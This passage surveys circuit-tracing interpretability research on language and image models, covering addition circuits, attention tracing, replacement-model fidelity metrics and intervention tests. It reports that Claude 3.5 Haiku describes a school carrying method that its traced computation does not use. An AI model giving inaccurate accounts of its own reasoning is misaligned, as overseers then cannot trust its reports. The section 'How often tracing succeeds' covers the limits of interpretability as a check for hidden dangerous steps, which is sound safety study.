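Among the published case studies, addition is the one in which researchers could check their interpretation of the features most thoroughly. The prompt is "calc: 36+59=", and Haiku answers 95. The attribution graph shows that, after the equals sign, several groups of features contribute to the answer in parallel. This differs from the method taught in school, which is to add the last digits, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

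One path handles approximate size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feed a feature for that combination, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. Another path handles only last digits. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. A third path has intermediate precision. Late in the network, the paths converge on features for sums ending in 95 and on the answer.

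Neither of the first two paths has to carry a 1. If the approximate path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5, 95 is the only candidate. The strategy works as long as the approximate path leaves a range of at most ten consecutive numbers that includes the correct sum.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle, such as the one for endings of 6 and 9, lookup table features, because they work like entries in a memorized addition table. The architecture makes some such step necessary. Suppose a feature's input is the sum of one term for the first number and another for the second, and we want it to activate whenever two numbers add up to 5. It should then activate for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, but not for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. With $f$ and $g$ for the two terms, the inputs satisfy

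$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would therefore also activate for a sum of 4 or 6, so no feature can detect a sum in a single step. A lookup feature for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 avoids this problem because swapping the second numbers keeps the same endings. For example, 36 + 59 and 16 + 29 become 36 + 29 and 16 + 59. Later features can then combine several lookup features into a sum.

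Because two-digit addition is such a small domain, the researchers could test each feature on every case. They ran all 10,000 prompts with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation on a 100 × 100 grid, with one axis for each number. Different kinds of feature produce different patterns. Ideal versions of them would look like this:

| Feature | Active for how many pairs | Pattern on the grid |
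|---|---|---|
| Second number ends in 9 | 1,000 | parallel stripes |
| First ends in 6, second in 9 | 100 | evenly spaced dots |
| Sum ends in 5 | 1,000 | evenly spaced diagonals |
| Sum is between 88 and 97 | 935 | one diagonal band |
| Sum ends in 95 | 100 | two diagonals |

A plot describes the feature completely on these prompts, so none of its activity goes unseen, which is a problem when inspecting neurons. The graph for 36 + 59 could still have been specific to that prompt. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues looked at the direct virtual weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. These weights are hard to interpret across the whole dictionary because the residual stream connects every feature to every later one, even when the two are never active together. When they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts, most of the connections made sense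 and formed a more general version of the same circuit. For example, features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

The plots also revealed mistakes. When the researchers had only examples from ordinary text, they mistook a 6 + 9 lookup feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, since a number ending in 5 tends to follow in both cases. The two are easier to tell apart on the grid, where a lookup feature for one order of the digits covers 100 pairs and the sum feature covers 1,000. The researchers also had trouble distinguishing approximate features of different precision, and distinguishing features that respond only to certain numbers from those that seemed to because those numbers were common in the dataset. No comparable grid exists for features about refusals or medical symptoms, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their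 labels for those features are considerably worse.

Some of the addition features were also active outside plain arithmetic prompts. Lindsey and colleagues found the 6 + 9 lookup feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 should last about 39 minutes. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this citation contained five features that had also appeared on the plain arithmetic prompts. The lookup feature's activity there would be hard to explain if it didn't represent addition. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognizes that these texts call for addition.

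When the researchers asked Haiku how it had arrived at 95, it described a quite different method, the one taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. Yet the graph for the conversational version of the question contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the original prompt. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Haiku's explanation is false if the graph is right, but the graph is based on the replacement model, so the conclusion can be no more certain than the graph. Suppressing the features in the original model did have largely the expected effects.

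Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found heuristics similar to those Ameisen and colleagues describe, but in the models' own neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead started from how models represent numbers and found periodic components, which they interpret as a calculation with several clocks that run at different speeds. The last-digit features fit this description because they repeat every ten numbers, but the features for numbers that begin with 95 do not. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a simpler way to divide up the computation, and that some of their less important features may be artefacts of a periodic code.

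### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, which they call existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". They say that even in these cases, the findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained user often sees the key steps within ten minutes and has the overall picture in an hour or two, although follow-up experiments take longer.

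The figure of a quarter is rough because it depends on which prompts the researchers chose and on what satisfied them, and they say the rate is hard to quantify. It is also not the probability that a published graph is correct, since researchers can be satisfied with a graph that is wrong.

The low rate matters most when a search finds nothing. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model's answer depends on a hidden dangerous step, and that a graph reveals such a step a quarter of the time when it exists and never shows one that doesn't exist. If the graph shows nothing suspicious, the probability falls only to 0.375/0.875, or about 43%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly expect that failing to find a problem with the current method would provide only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

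### What the graphs leave out

Some failures come from the replacement model's errors, but others would remain even with a perfect transcoder, because the graph takes the attention patterns as given. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the features on "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", which shows only that the model copied the name from earlier in the text, not why it attended to that word. Earlier research on small models had already answered that question by finding heads that attend to whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could count as a step backwards here.

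The same problem appears less obviously in multiple-choice questions. In one example, the question is when World War II ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B in the list of options. The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945, because that happened when attention selected the option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like these.

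The graphs also include only active features, although a model can give an answer because a feature is inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and they are active by default when someone asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. Suppose one of these features has a threshold of 1.0 and receives 1.5 from the question and −0.8 from the name. Its total input of 0.7 is below the threshold, so the feature is inactive and the graph omits it, along with the −0.8 edge that explains why the model answered.

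Researchers can add an inactive feature by hand if they suspect it matters, but with tens of millions to choose from, they need a way to find candidates. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features active on at least one of them. This works well when there is an obvious contrast, but it partly loses the method's main advantage, which is that users don't need a hypothesis in advance.

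### Explaining attention as well

The first substantial remedy for the attention problem came a few months after the original graphs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly a head attends from one position to another. The score is a product of the streams at the two positions, with a matrix $W_{QK}$ in between. If we write each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

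$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j z_i z_j\,(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $q$ is the position that attends, $k$ is the position it attends to, and $i$ and $j$ index the active features at $q$ and $k$ respectively. If a feature for first names has activation 2, a feature for titles such as "Aunt" has activation 3, and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues rank them by the size of their contributions.

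They also wanted to know which heads carry each edge, which was harder with transcoders. If every layer has ten heads, a signal that crosses five layers can take 11⁵ = 161,051 routes, because in each layer it can pass through one of the ten heads or bypass them all. So they trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream of every layer, which meant each edge crossed only one layer. However, SAEs don't replace the MLP computation, so edges through MLP layers are no longer linear and may be hard to interpret or hold only for the prompt being studied. Methods that kept the transcoders accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

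Kamath and colleagues explained how attention heads help a model predict "Sally" after a second "Aunt". At the first "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles and copy information from "Aunt", so that "Sally" carries a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it matches both as a name in general and as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Their account leaves out word order, which would matter in a text with several aunts.

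The trace explains only part of how the model answers the multiple-choice question. The attention heads that select option B respond to features for a correct answer, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. But error nodes hide most of the computation that identifies 1945 as the correct answer.

The researchers also asked Haiku whether 18 + 5 = 23. They found no clear sign that the model calculated the sum and then compared it with 23, as they had expected it to. Instead, features for numbers 5 apart interacted with the 5 in the prompt. One set of heads attended more strongly when the two agreed, and another when they conflicted. The same heads helped judge whether a banana is yellow. Haiku may therefore use different mechanisms to check a sum and to produce one, so the circuit for 36 + 59 doesn't necessarily show how it handles addition in general.

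The attention a position gets depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own, because a head divides a fixed total of attention among them. If "Sally" has a score of 3 and the only other position has a score of 1, "Sally" gets 88% of the head's attention. If the other score rises to 3, the share for "Sally" falls to 50%, although nothing about "Sally" has changed. Kamath and colleagues can see the scores at all positions but still have to look through them by hand to find out why the other positions got less attention.

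Another approach is to replace the attention layers too. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a substitute called Lorsa, which breaks an attention layer into a larger number of sparsely active heads. Each head writes along a single direction, as a transcoder feature does. They wanted the part of each head that determines where it attends to be one-dimensional too, but performance dropped significantly when they reduced its dimension. It is therefore simpler to describe what a Lorsa head writes than why it attends where it does.

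OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, combines Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* lists the team's release for that small open model under April 2026. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can generate graphs in which attention has its own nodes, and see which pairs of features made a node attend from one position to another. Neuronpedia has redrawn the Dallas graph this way. These graphs cover more of the computation than the originals, but the second set of learned units adds another source of error. The announcement gives no figures for how closely the complete model matches Qwen3-1.7B.

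Researchers can also change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training of GPT-2 that sets most of its attention to zero. The sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of what attention contributes to an average edge. In one example, five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the original. But the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model. To use it for the original GPT-2, researchers would have to show that the extra training simplified the existing mechanism rather than replacing it.

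## Measurement: how closely the substitute reproduces activations and outputs

An attribution graph explains only the part of the computation that the features reproduce, since error nodes supply the rest. Researchers estimate how large that part is by comparing the substitute's activations with the original model's at each layer, by running the whole substitute and comparing its predictions with the original's, or by calculating how much of a graph depends on error nodes. A substitute can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

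### From 11.5% error to 50% agreement

The 10-million-feature substitute that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer research model had a reconstruction error of 11.5% at an L0 of 88, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7% at an L0 of 235. These errors are fractions of variance, which is a squared quantity, so with an 11.5% error the missing part is typically √0.115, or about 34%, as long as the output's departure from its average. For Haiku, it is about 47% as long.

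Larger dictionaries reduced the error on both models. L0 stayed roughly the same in the 18-layer model and fell in Haiku, where the researchers had to raise the sparsity penalty for larger dictionaries, which otherwise activated more features per token. As a baseline, they used the model's own neurons, with every activation below a threshold set to zero. Both kinds of transcoder clearly beat this baseline, although Shabalin and Piotrowski later found that pruned neurons can beat transcoders on KL divergence.

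Researchers measure reconstruction error at each layer using the original model's activations as input. Ameisen and colleagues ran a harder test on their 18-layer substitute, replacing all the MLP layers at once. Its most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time. Substitutes with smaller dictionaries or per-layer transcoders matched less often.

The prompts came from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. The researchers kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. One prompt, from a patent, describes an optical fiber that "is optically", and the next word is "coupled". The filter excludes easy tokens, on which almost any substitute would agree with the original, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher than 50%. But it also excludes tokens the original gets wrong, where several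 candidates often have similar probabilities and a small error can change their order. We therefore can't convert the 50% into a rate for ordinary text.

Comparing only the top token also discards information. Suppose the original gives "coupled" 41% and "connected" 39%, while the substitute gives them 39% and 41%. That counts as a mismatch, although the KL divergence is only about 0.001. If the original gives three candidates 75%, 15% and 10% and the substitute gives them 40%, 35% and 25%, that counts as a match, although the divergence is 0.25.

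Some of the agreement may have little to do with the features. The attention layers run as they do in the original, and they can make some predictions with little help from the features, such as "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the prompt. To measure this contribution, researchers could replace each MLP layer's output with its average and run the same prompts. The 50% agreement would be much more impressive if agreement in this test were 10% than if it were 40%.

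### How errors compound

When the substitute replaces every MLP layer, its later features read a residual stream altered by earlier errors, which never happened in training. The errors grow because later layers respond to them. For example, a feature with a threshold of 1.0 might read 1.05 from the original model's stream. If earlier errors lower that reading to 0.95, the feature stays off, so a change of about 10% in its input removes its whole output. A feature just below its threshold can also switch on by mistake. Attention can make the errors worse, because a head that reads an altered stream may attend to a different token. Without these effects, the errors would only add up, and the sum of 17 independent layer outputs of equal size, each with an 11.5% error, would also have an 11.5% error.

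*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* measures the effect most directly, using CLIP, an image model that learned to match images with captions. CLIP's vision transformer cuts an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds a summary token. CLIP compares the summary token's final vector with the candidate labels. The cross-layer transcoder had 128 active features per token at each layer. The table gives CLIP's accuracy on a 100-category image set as the transcoder replaced more of the 12 MLP layers, numbered 0 to 11.

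| MLP layers replaced | Accuracy, all tokens replaced | Accuracy, only the summary token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65% | 61.65% |
| 10 to 11 | 61.20% | 61.39% |
| 7 to 11 | 62.08% | 61.86% |
| 3 to 11 | 54.84% | 61.69% |
| 0 to 11 | 51.12% | 61.74% |

The losses don't follow the reconstruction error. The fit was worst around layers 7 to 9, where the transcoder reproduced about 86% of the variance, compared with at least 96% at the first and last layers. But replacing layers 7 to 11 caused no loss, while extending the replacement to the first three layers, where the fit was much better, led to a loss of almost four points. Early errors have more layers in which to grow, and the early layers might also be more sensitive to errors. This experiment can't separate the two explanations because every replaced range ends at the last layer. Replacing only layers 0 to 2 would help distinguish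 them.

The apparent success in the right-hand column comes from a much easier test, in which the original model still processes all 49 image patches, out of 50 tokens in this version of CLIP. At every layer, attention can bring correct information from the patches to the summary token, which limits how far errors can build up. Tracing how the model recognized an object requires a substitute that also works on the patches.

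### Scoring a single graph

Because an average over many prompts doesn't show how good the graph for a particular prompt is, Ameisen and colleagues calculate two scores for each graph. Both scores use the same influences as pruning, normalized so that the inputs to each node sum to 1.

The replacement score is the share of the answer's influence that we can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without meeting an error node. The completeness score asks a more lenient question: how much of each node's direct input comes from something other than an error node? It averages the answers over the nodes, and nodes with more influence on the output count for more. If $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes and $b_t$ is the node's influence on the output, with a value of 1 for the output itself, then

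$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t b_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t b_t}$$

In a very small graph, the output might get 0.6 of its input from one feature and 0.4 from an error node, while the feature gets 0.7 of its input from the tokens and 0.3 from another error node. The only error-free path goes from the tokens through the feature to the output, so the replacement score is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The completeness score averages the error-free shares of the output's input (0.6) and the feature's input (0.7), with weights of 1 and 0.6, which gives (0.6 + 0.42)/1.6, or about 0.64. Completeness is higher because it counts the feature's whole contribution to the output, including the part that comes from an error node.

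The difference matters when we compare the two kinds of transcoder. One of the example prompts is "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". With 10 million features in both cases, the graphs had these scores:

| Substitute | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

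The cross-layer transcoder scores only slightly higher than the per-layer transcoders on completeness but much higher on replacement, probably mostly because its paths are shorter. On another prompt, about capital cities, the average path from the tokens to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the input at each step is free of error with the cross-layer transcoder, about 0.8^2.3 = 60% is still free of error at the end of the path. With 78% per step for the per-layer transcoders, the figure is about 0.78^3.7 = 40%. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from two prompts, but they are close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

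The cross-layer transcoder therefore scores higher mainly because its explanations are shorter, not because its features are more accurate. The higher score is justified if the original model computes the answer in fewer steps than the per-layer graph suggests. But the score also rises if the cross-layer features skip steps that the original takes. In the extreme case, a substitute could have one feature for each memorized prompt, leading straight from the tokens to the answer. Its replacement score would be excellent, but we would learn nothing from it about the original's intermediate steps.

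Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores on the test prompts more than any other change in method. Adding features also helped a lot, though with diminishing returns. These averages are for unpruned graphs. Pruning lowers the scores because everything it removes counts as error. For the acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes (a lax pruning setting), 0.70 with 55 (the default), and 0.58 with 27. The simplified diagrams in the case studies contain even less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score them because the diagrams omit, by design, some necessary but uninteresting features, such as one that indicates that the prompt is a math problem.

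### Other transformers, other percentages

Some results from image models look far better than 50%. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP recognizes abstract concepts such as "angry" in simple icons. When they replaced all 12 MLP layers with per-layer transcoders, CLIP's first choice of concept stayed the same for 90.2% of images, and its accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

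This substitute's accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the original model's, but its first choice differed on 9.8% of images, so accuracy alone overstates how closely it matches the original. Some of the changes corrected wrong answers, which partly offset the correct answers lost elsewhere. If both figures cover the same images, the substitute lost the correct answer on between 1.4% and 5.6% of them. Agreement with the original is the better measure for a replacement model, because correcting the original's mistakes also means not reproducing its outputs.

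Ding and colleagues allowed 1,024 active features per token at each layer, or about 12,000 over the whole network, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model. Their result therefore doesn't show that transcoders imitate CLIP better than they imitate a language model. Each layer's output has only 768 entries, fewer than the number of active features used to predict it. In the earlier CLIP experiments, with 128 active features per layer, replacing every layer with per-layer transcoders lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 70.1% on another set of 100 categories. The images, training data and versions of CLIP differ too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to sparsity. A substitute with 1,024 active features per layer is also much harder to read.

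The tests also differ in difficulty. CLIP's options were a fixed list of concepts, while a language model's options are its whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens, and several of them are often plausible continuations. Ding and colleagues also didn't remove the images on which CLIP was confident. Suppose 80% of their images were easy and the substitute agreed with CLIP on 98% of those. Agreement on the other 20% would then have to be only 59% to give the overall rate of 90.2%. The true split could be quite different, but filtering out confident cases, as was done for the language model, could remove much of the CLIP substitute's apparent advantage.

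Results for image generators are even harder to compare, because there is no single next token to match. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 [schnell], which turns random noise into an image in a few steps, guided by a text prompt. The model has separate MLP layers for image and text, and the researchers compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at three depths for both. With the same number of active features, the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs as well as the SAEs or slightly better. This is a good result because an SAE receives the output it has to rebuild, while a transcoder has to predict it from the layer's input.

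Mazur and colleagues' graphs explain what activates a single feature, not a whole image. For features in the image part, other features accounted for 46% of the input in the pruned graph, error nodes for 30% and the network's initial inputs for 12%. Pruning and cut-offs removed the rest. In the text part, features accounted for 84%. Not all of the 30% reflects poor reconstruction, because the researchers also count paths as errors if their algorithm reached its compute limit before tracing them. The 46% therefore measures neither agreement nor completeness in Ameisen and colleagues' sense.

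The names of the measures can mislead because papers define them differently. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues report a "faithfulness" of 94.1% for circuits in an image classifier. They use SAE features of the residual stream, which don't replace the MLP computation. Their score measures how much of the classifier's preference for a category remains when only the features in the circuit keep their values and all others take a typical value. Their "completeness" measures how much remains after they remove the circuit, so lower is better, whereas Ameisen and colleagues use the word for the share of input that doesn't come from errors, so higher is better.

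### Unusual inputs

Average error is a poor measure of error on rare inputs. If 1% of tokens had an error of 100% and the rest had 20.9%, the average would still be 21.7%, the figure for Haiku. Most people running a model on ordinary text would never notice those tokens, but someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour may care about them more than about all the others.

One example is the scrambled request for malware, which produced almost nothing but error nodes on the prompt's words. Haiku refused it, so the original model processed enough of the text to detect the danger. The local replacement model also refuses, because its error nodes guarantee the same output, but its features explain almost none of the path from the words to the refusal.

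A graph full of error nodes has a low replacement score, so a researcher can see that the trace has failed. A more worrying failure occurs when features activate on an unfamiliar input but reproduce the output through the wrong steps, because the replacement and completeness scores may both be high.

A substitute can still work outside its training data. Ding and colleagues trained their transcoders on ImageNet photographs, but the transcoders still reproduced 92.2% of the variance in CLIP's MLP outputs when tested on icons. Icons may be the easier case because they consist largely of colours, shapes and objects also found in photographs, whereas the scrambled request may depend on ways of recognizing damaged words that the features never had to learn from ordinary text. The large number of active features probably also helped on the icons. To find out what matters most, researchers could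 gradually scramble a set of ordinary prompts and plot the replacement score against the amount of scrambling.

### Agreement as evidence

If the full substitute predicts "Houston" where the original predicts "Austin", its features don't fully explain how the original reached "Austin". They may still explain part of it, since a feature for Texas could be correct even if a later error changes the city. The 50% agreement rate therefore doesn't mean that half of all graphs are wrong, or that the other half are right.

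A long run of matches shows that a substitute is reliable on similar inputs. If it disagreed with the original model on 1% of prompts, the chance of 300 matches in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 matches on randomly chosen prompts, we could be fairly confident that it disagrees on less than 1% of prompts of that kind. That is enough if we only want to predict the model's answers to such prompts, but the estimate wouldn't cover scrambled requests if the sample contained none.

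A substitute that goes straight from Dallas to Austin could give the same answers as one that goes through Texas on every prompt about cities and capitals, so more matches of this kind would not show which one takes the same steps as the original. To find out, we would have to change the intermediate step in the original, for example by replacing Texas with California.

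## Intervention: whether perturbing the original has the predicted effect

Lindsey and colleagues tried this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found the California features by tracing a second prompt, about the capital of the state containing Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Experiments like this are the main evidence that an attribution graph describes the original model and not just the replacement model. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the experiments could have had a different result.

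### Changing one feature in the original model

The substitute supplies the feature, and the original model does the rest:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and use the transcoder's encoder to read the feature's activation $z$.
2. Choose a new value $z'$, such as zero to remove the feature or a multiple of $z$ to strengthen it.
3. Multiply the difference by the feature's decoder vector $d$, and add the result, $\Delta = (z' - z)\,d$, to the output of the original MLP layer.
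4. Run the remaining layers of the original model.
5. Compare the changes in later features and in the next-token probabilities with the graph's predictions.

In the earlier example, the graph predicted that removing a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 would lower a target's input from 1.2 to 0.4 and switch it off. If the feature's decoder vector is (0.5, −1), removing the feature means adding (−2, 4) to the MLP output. Setting the feature to −4 instead of 0 doubles the change, so the predicted input is −0.4.

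Because we add only the difference, the rest of the MLP output stays as it was, including the part that the transcoder fails to reproduce. In their image generator, Mazur and colleagues instead let the transcoder compute the whole output of the layer they were changing, which also brings in the transcoder's reconstruction error.

Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their recorded values during these experiments, because the graph's edges are computed with those patterns. This tests the graph under the conditions it was built for, but it leaves out any effect the perturbation would have had on where the heads attend.

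### Which predictions can fail

Some of the graph's predictions are almost certain to hold. If the graph has a positive edge from feature A to feature B, removing A subtracts the contribution the edge measures, so B's activation has to fall. Ameisen and colleagues say such direct effects are "nearly forced to be confirmed".

Suppose that in the graph, A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. The real test of removing A is whether C and the token change, because B is a unit of the transcoder, while the layer that has to respond consists of the original model's neurons. If the graph is right, these neurons will stop writing B's decoder vector. If they were responding to something else in the stream, they will keep writing it, and neither C nor the token will change. Lindsey and colleagues add that even a correct direct effect can disappear if mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh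 it. They consider effects on the original model's output the most important validation.

On the Dallas prompt, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the features for Texas and for saying "Austin", but hardly affected those for saying a capital. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the features for saying a capital and left those for Texas mostly unchanged. Haiku named other state capitals when the "Dallas" features were suppressed, and gave completions that weren't capitals when the "say a capital" features were suppressed.

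A graph can also predict where a feature matters. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet about a hungry man and a carrot, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break before the second line, which ended in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and added one for "green" in separate trials at different tokens. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. This is a stricter test than changing the features everywhere, because a vector that just promoted "green" might have worked at other positions too. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, which could mean that Haiku doesn't always plan or that the dictionary lacks the features.

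### Features that write to many layers

Removing a cross-layer feature by subtracting its contribution at every layer it writes to as the model runs can count the same effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes 1 unit into the output of layer 2 and 1 unit into the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may write its unit only because layer 2 wrote one first. If so, subtracting 1 at layer 2 also lowers layer 3's output by 1. Subtracting another 1 at layer 3 then brings the total change to 3, although the feature contributed only 2.

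Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance from an unperturbed run, then hold a range of layers at those values. In the example, layers 2 and 3 each fall by exactly 1. The original model's MLP layers respond freely only after that range.

The experimenter has to choose where the range ends. A short range misses whatever the feature writes to later layers, but a longer one leaves fewer layers that can respond to the change. If the range covered the whole model, no MLP layer could respond, so the experiment couldn't test those responses. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features from layer 13 onwards, such as the one for saying "DAG". If the range includes those layers, these later features can't pass on the change, so the measured effect should shrink.

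An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond to one another. But the replacement model, whose accuracy the experiment is meant to test, computes these responses, and each round of encoding and decoding can add error. Per-layer transcoders simplify the experiment because each feature writes to only one layer.

### How well graphs predict the effect of removing a feature

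Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and recorded how much the features downstream changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the total influence of one feature on another in the graph, counting paths of every length.

A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If the graph ranks four effects from smallest to largest and the experiment reverses the top two, the correlation is 0.8. A value of 0.72 means the graph is a good guide to which effects are larger, although it puts many of them out of order. In the researchers' example plots, relatively few pairs have a strong predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

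The correlation doesn't measure how well the graph predicts the size of the effects. Predictions of 1, 2 and 3 would have a perfect rank correlation with measured effects of 1, 2 and 1,000. It also ignores the sign of the effects, because the graph's influence scores are unsigned, so a feature that rises when it should fall can still count in the graph's favour. Each change covered the feature's own layer and the next two, which makes direct effects on features in those layers nearly automatic. A correlation for more distant pairs alone would be better evidence about the original model.

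A similar test on the model's output avoids part of this problem. After removing each feature, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the new and original next-token probabilities. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted this divergence better than its direct edge to the output, which in turn predicted it better than the feature's activation. So the graph's multi-step paths help predict how much a feature affects the original model's output.

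### Comparing the complete response

The local replacement model also predicts how the whole vector of activations should respond to a change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by applying the same perturbation at one token to their 18-layer research model and to its local replacement. Some perturbations changed an earlier feature, some followed a feature's encoder direction, and some were random. At each later layer, they subtracted each model's unperturbed activations from its perturbed ones to get a vector of changes.

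One layer after the perturbation, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These two figures fit together. If both vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them is

$$1^2 + 1^2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$$

At this point, the difference in direction is enough to explain the error. For comparison, a model that predicted no change would have an error of 1.

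The disagreement grows over later layers. The direction gradually becomes less accurate, while the length can become far off. If the replacement's vector were three times as long as the original's and the cosine similarity were still 0.8, the error would be 9 + 1 − 4.8 = 5.2, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

The researchers suspect that the frozen normalization causes the errors in length. Suppose a perturbation doubles the stream from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The original model divides by the new length, 10, so the next layer receives (0.6, 0.8), as it did before. The local replacement still divides by the old length, 5, so its next layer receives (1.2, 1.6). Real perturbations rarely just stretch the stream, but whenever they lengthen it, normalization dampens the original's response but not the replacement's. Recalculating the normalization factors in the replacement would show how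 much of the disagreement this explains.

Larger dictionaries did somewhat worse on this test, slightly in direction and more clearly in length, even though they reproduce activations and outputs better. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error could therefore result in a less faithful one. The cross-layer design doesn't seem to be the main problem. Per-layer transcoders had similar accuracy in direction and a lower error after one layer, but in the largest ones the errors built up slightly faster.

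Both models again used fixed attention patterns, so the figures leave out any disagreement about where to attend.

### Why the case studies look better

The case studies seem more successful than these measurements suggest, partly because their checks are easier to pass. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse". They usually change several features at once, check whether later features and outputs move in the expected direction, and report the range of layers with the largest effect. In principle, though, a graph predicts how strongly any one feature affects any other, from any layer.

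Choosing the best range makes the intervention more likely to appear successful. If each of ten ranges had an independent 10% chance of producing a convincing effect by luck, at least one would do so 65% of the time. Overlapping ranges aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but choosing the best one would still favour the graph.

Researchers can also adjust the strength of the change. The acronym graph has a group of features for saying a word whose second letter is "A". Reversing the group's activation had only a minor effect, but the predicted effect appeared at five times that strength. The researchers often need such strong changes, and they suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. For example, if the Texas features carry half of the model's signal for Texas, setting them to zero leaves the other half, while reversing them cancels it.

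That is a reasonable explanation, but transcoder features never have negative activations on ordinary text, so reversing them can put the model in a state it would never reach by itself. A strong push is also less specific. If we push the residual stream 10 units along a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.3 to the direction that matters, the stream still moves 3 units along that direction.

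Some results are too specific to explain this way. A badly chosen vector might stop Haiku from outputting "Austin", but it would be unlikely to make it output "Sacramento". But the California features might promote "Sacramento" directly, without the steps that lead from a state to its capital. We could check by making the same swap in a prompt about the state's largest city. If the features represent California, Haiku should output "Los Angeles".

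A striking output is easy to overinterpret. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But when they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, while the same explanation would predict 92.

Mazur and colleagues took more precautions in ten of their image-generation experiments. Annotators blindly compared images made with and without an intervention and answered a question fixed in advance. With the same number of features, intervening on those chosen from the graph corrected an object's habitual colour more often than intervening on the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active together with the target. This suggests that the graph's connections provide information beyond a list of relevant features.

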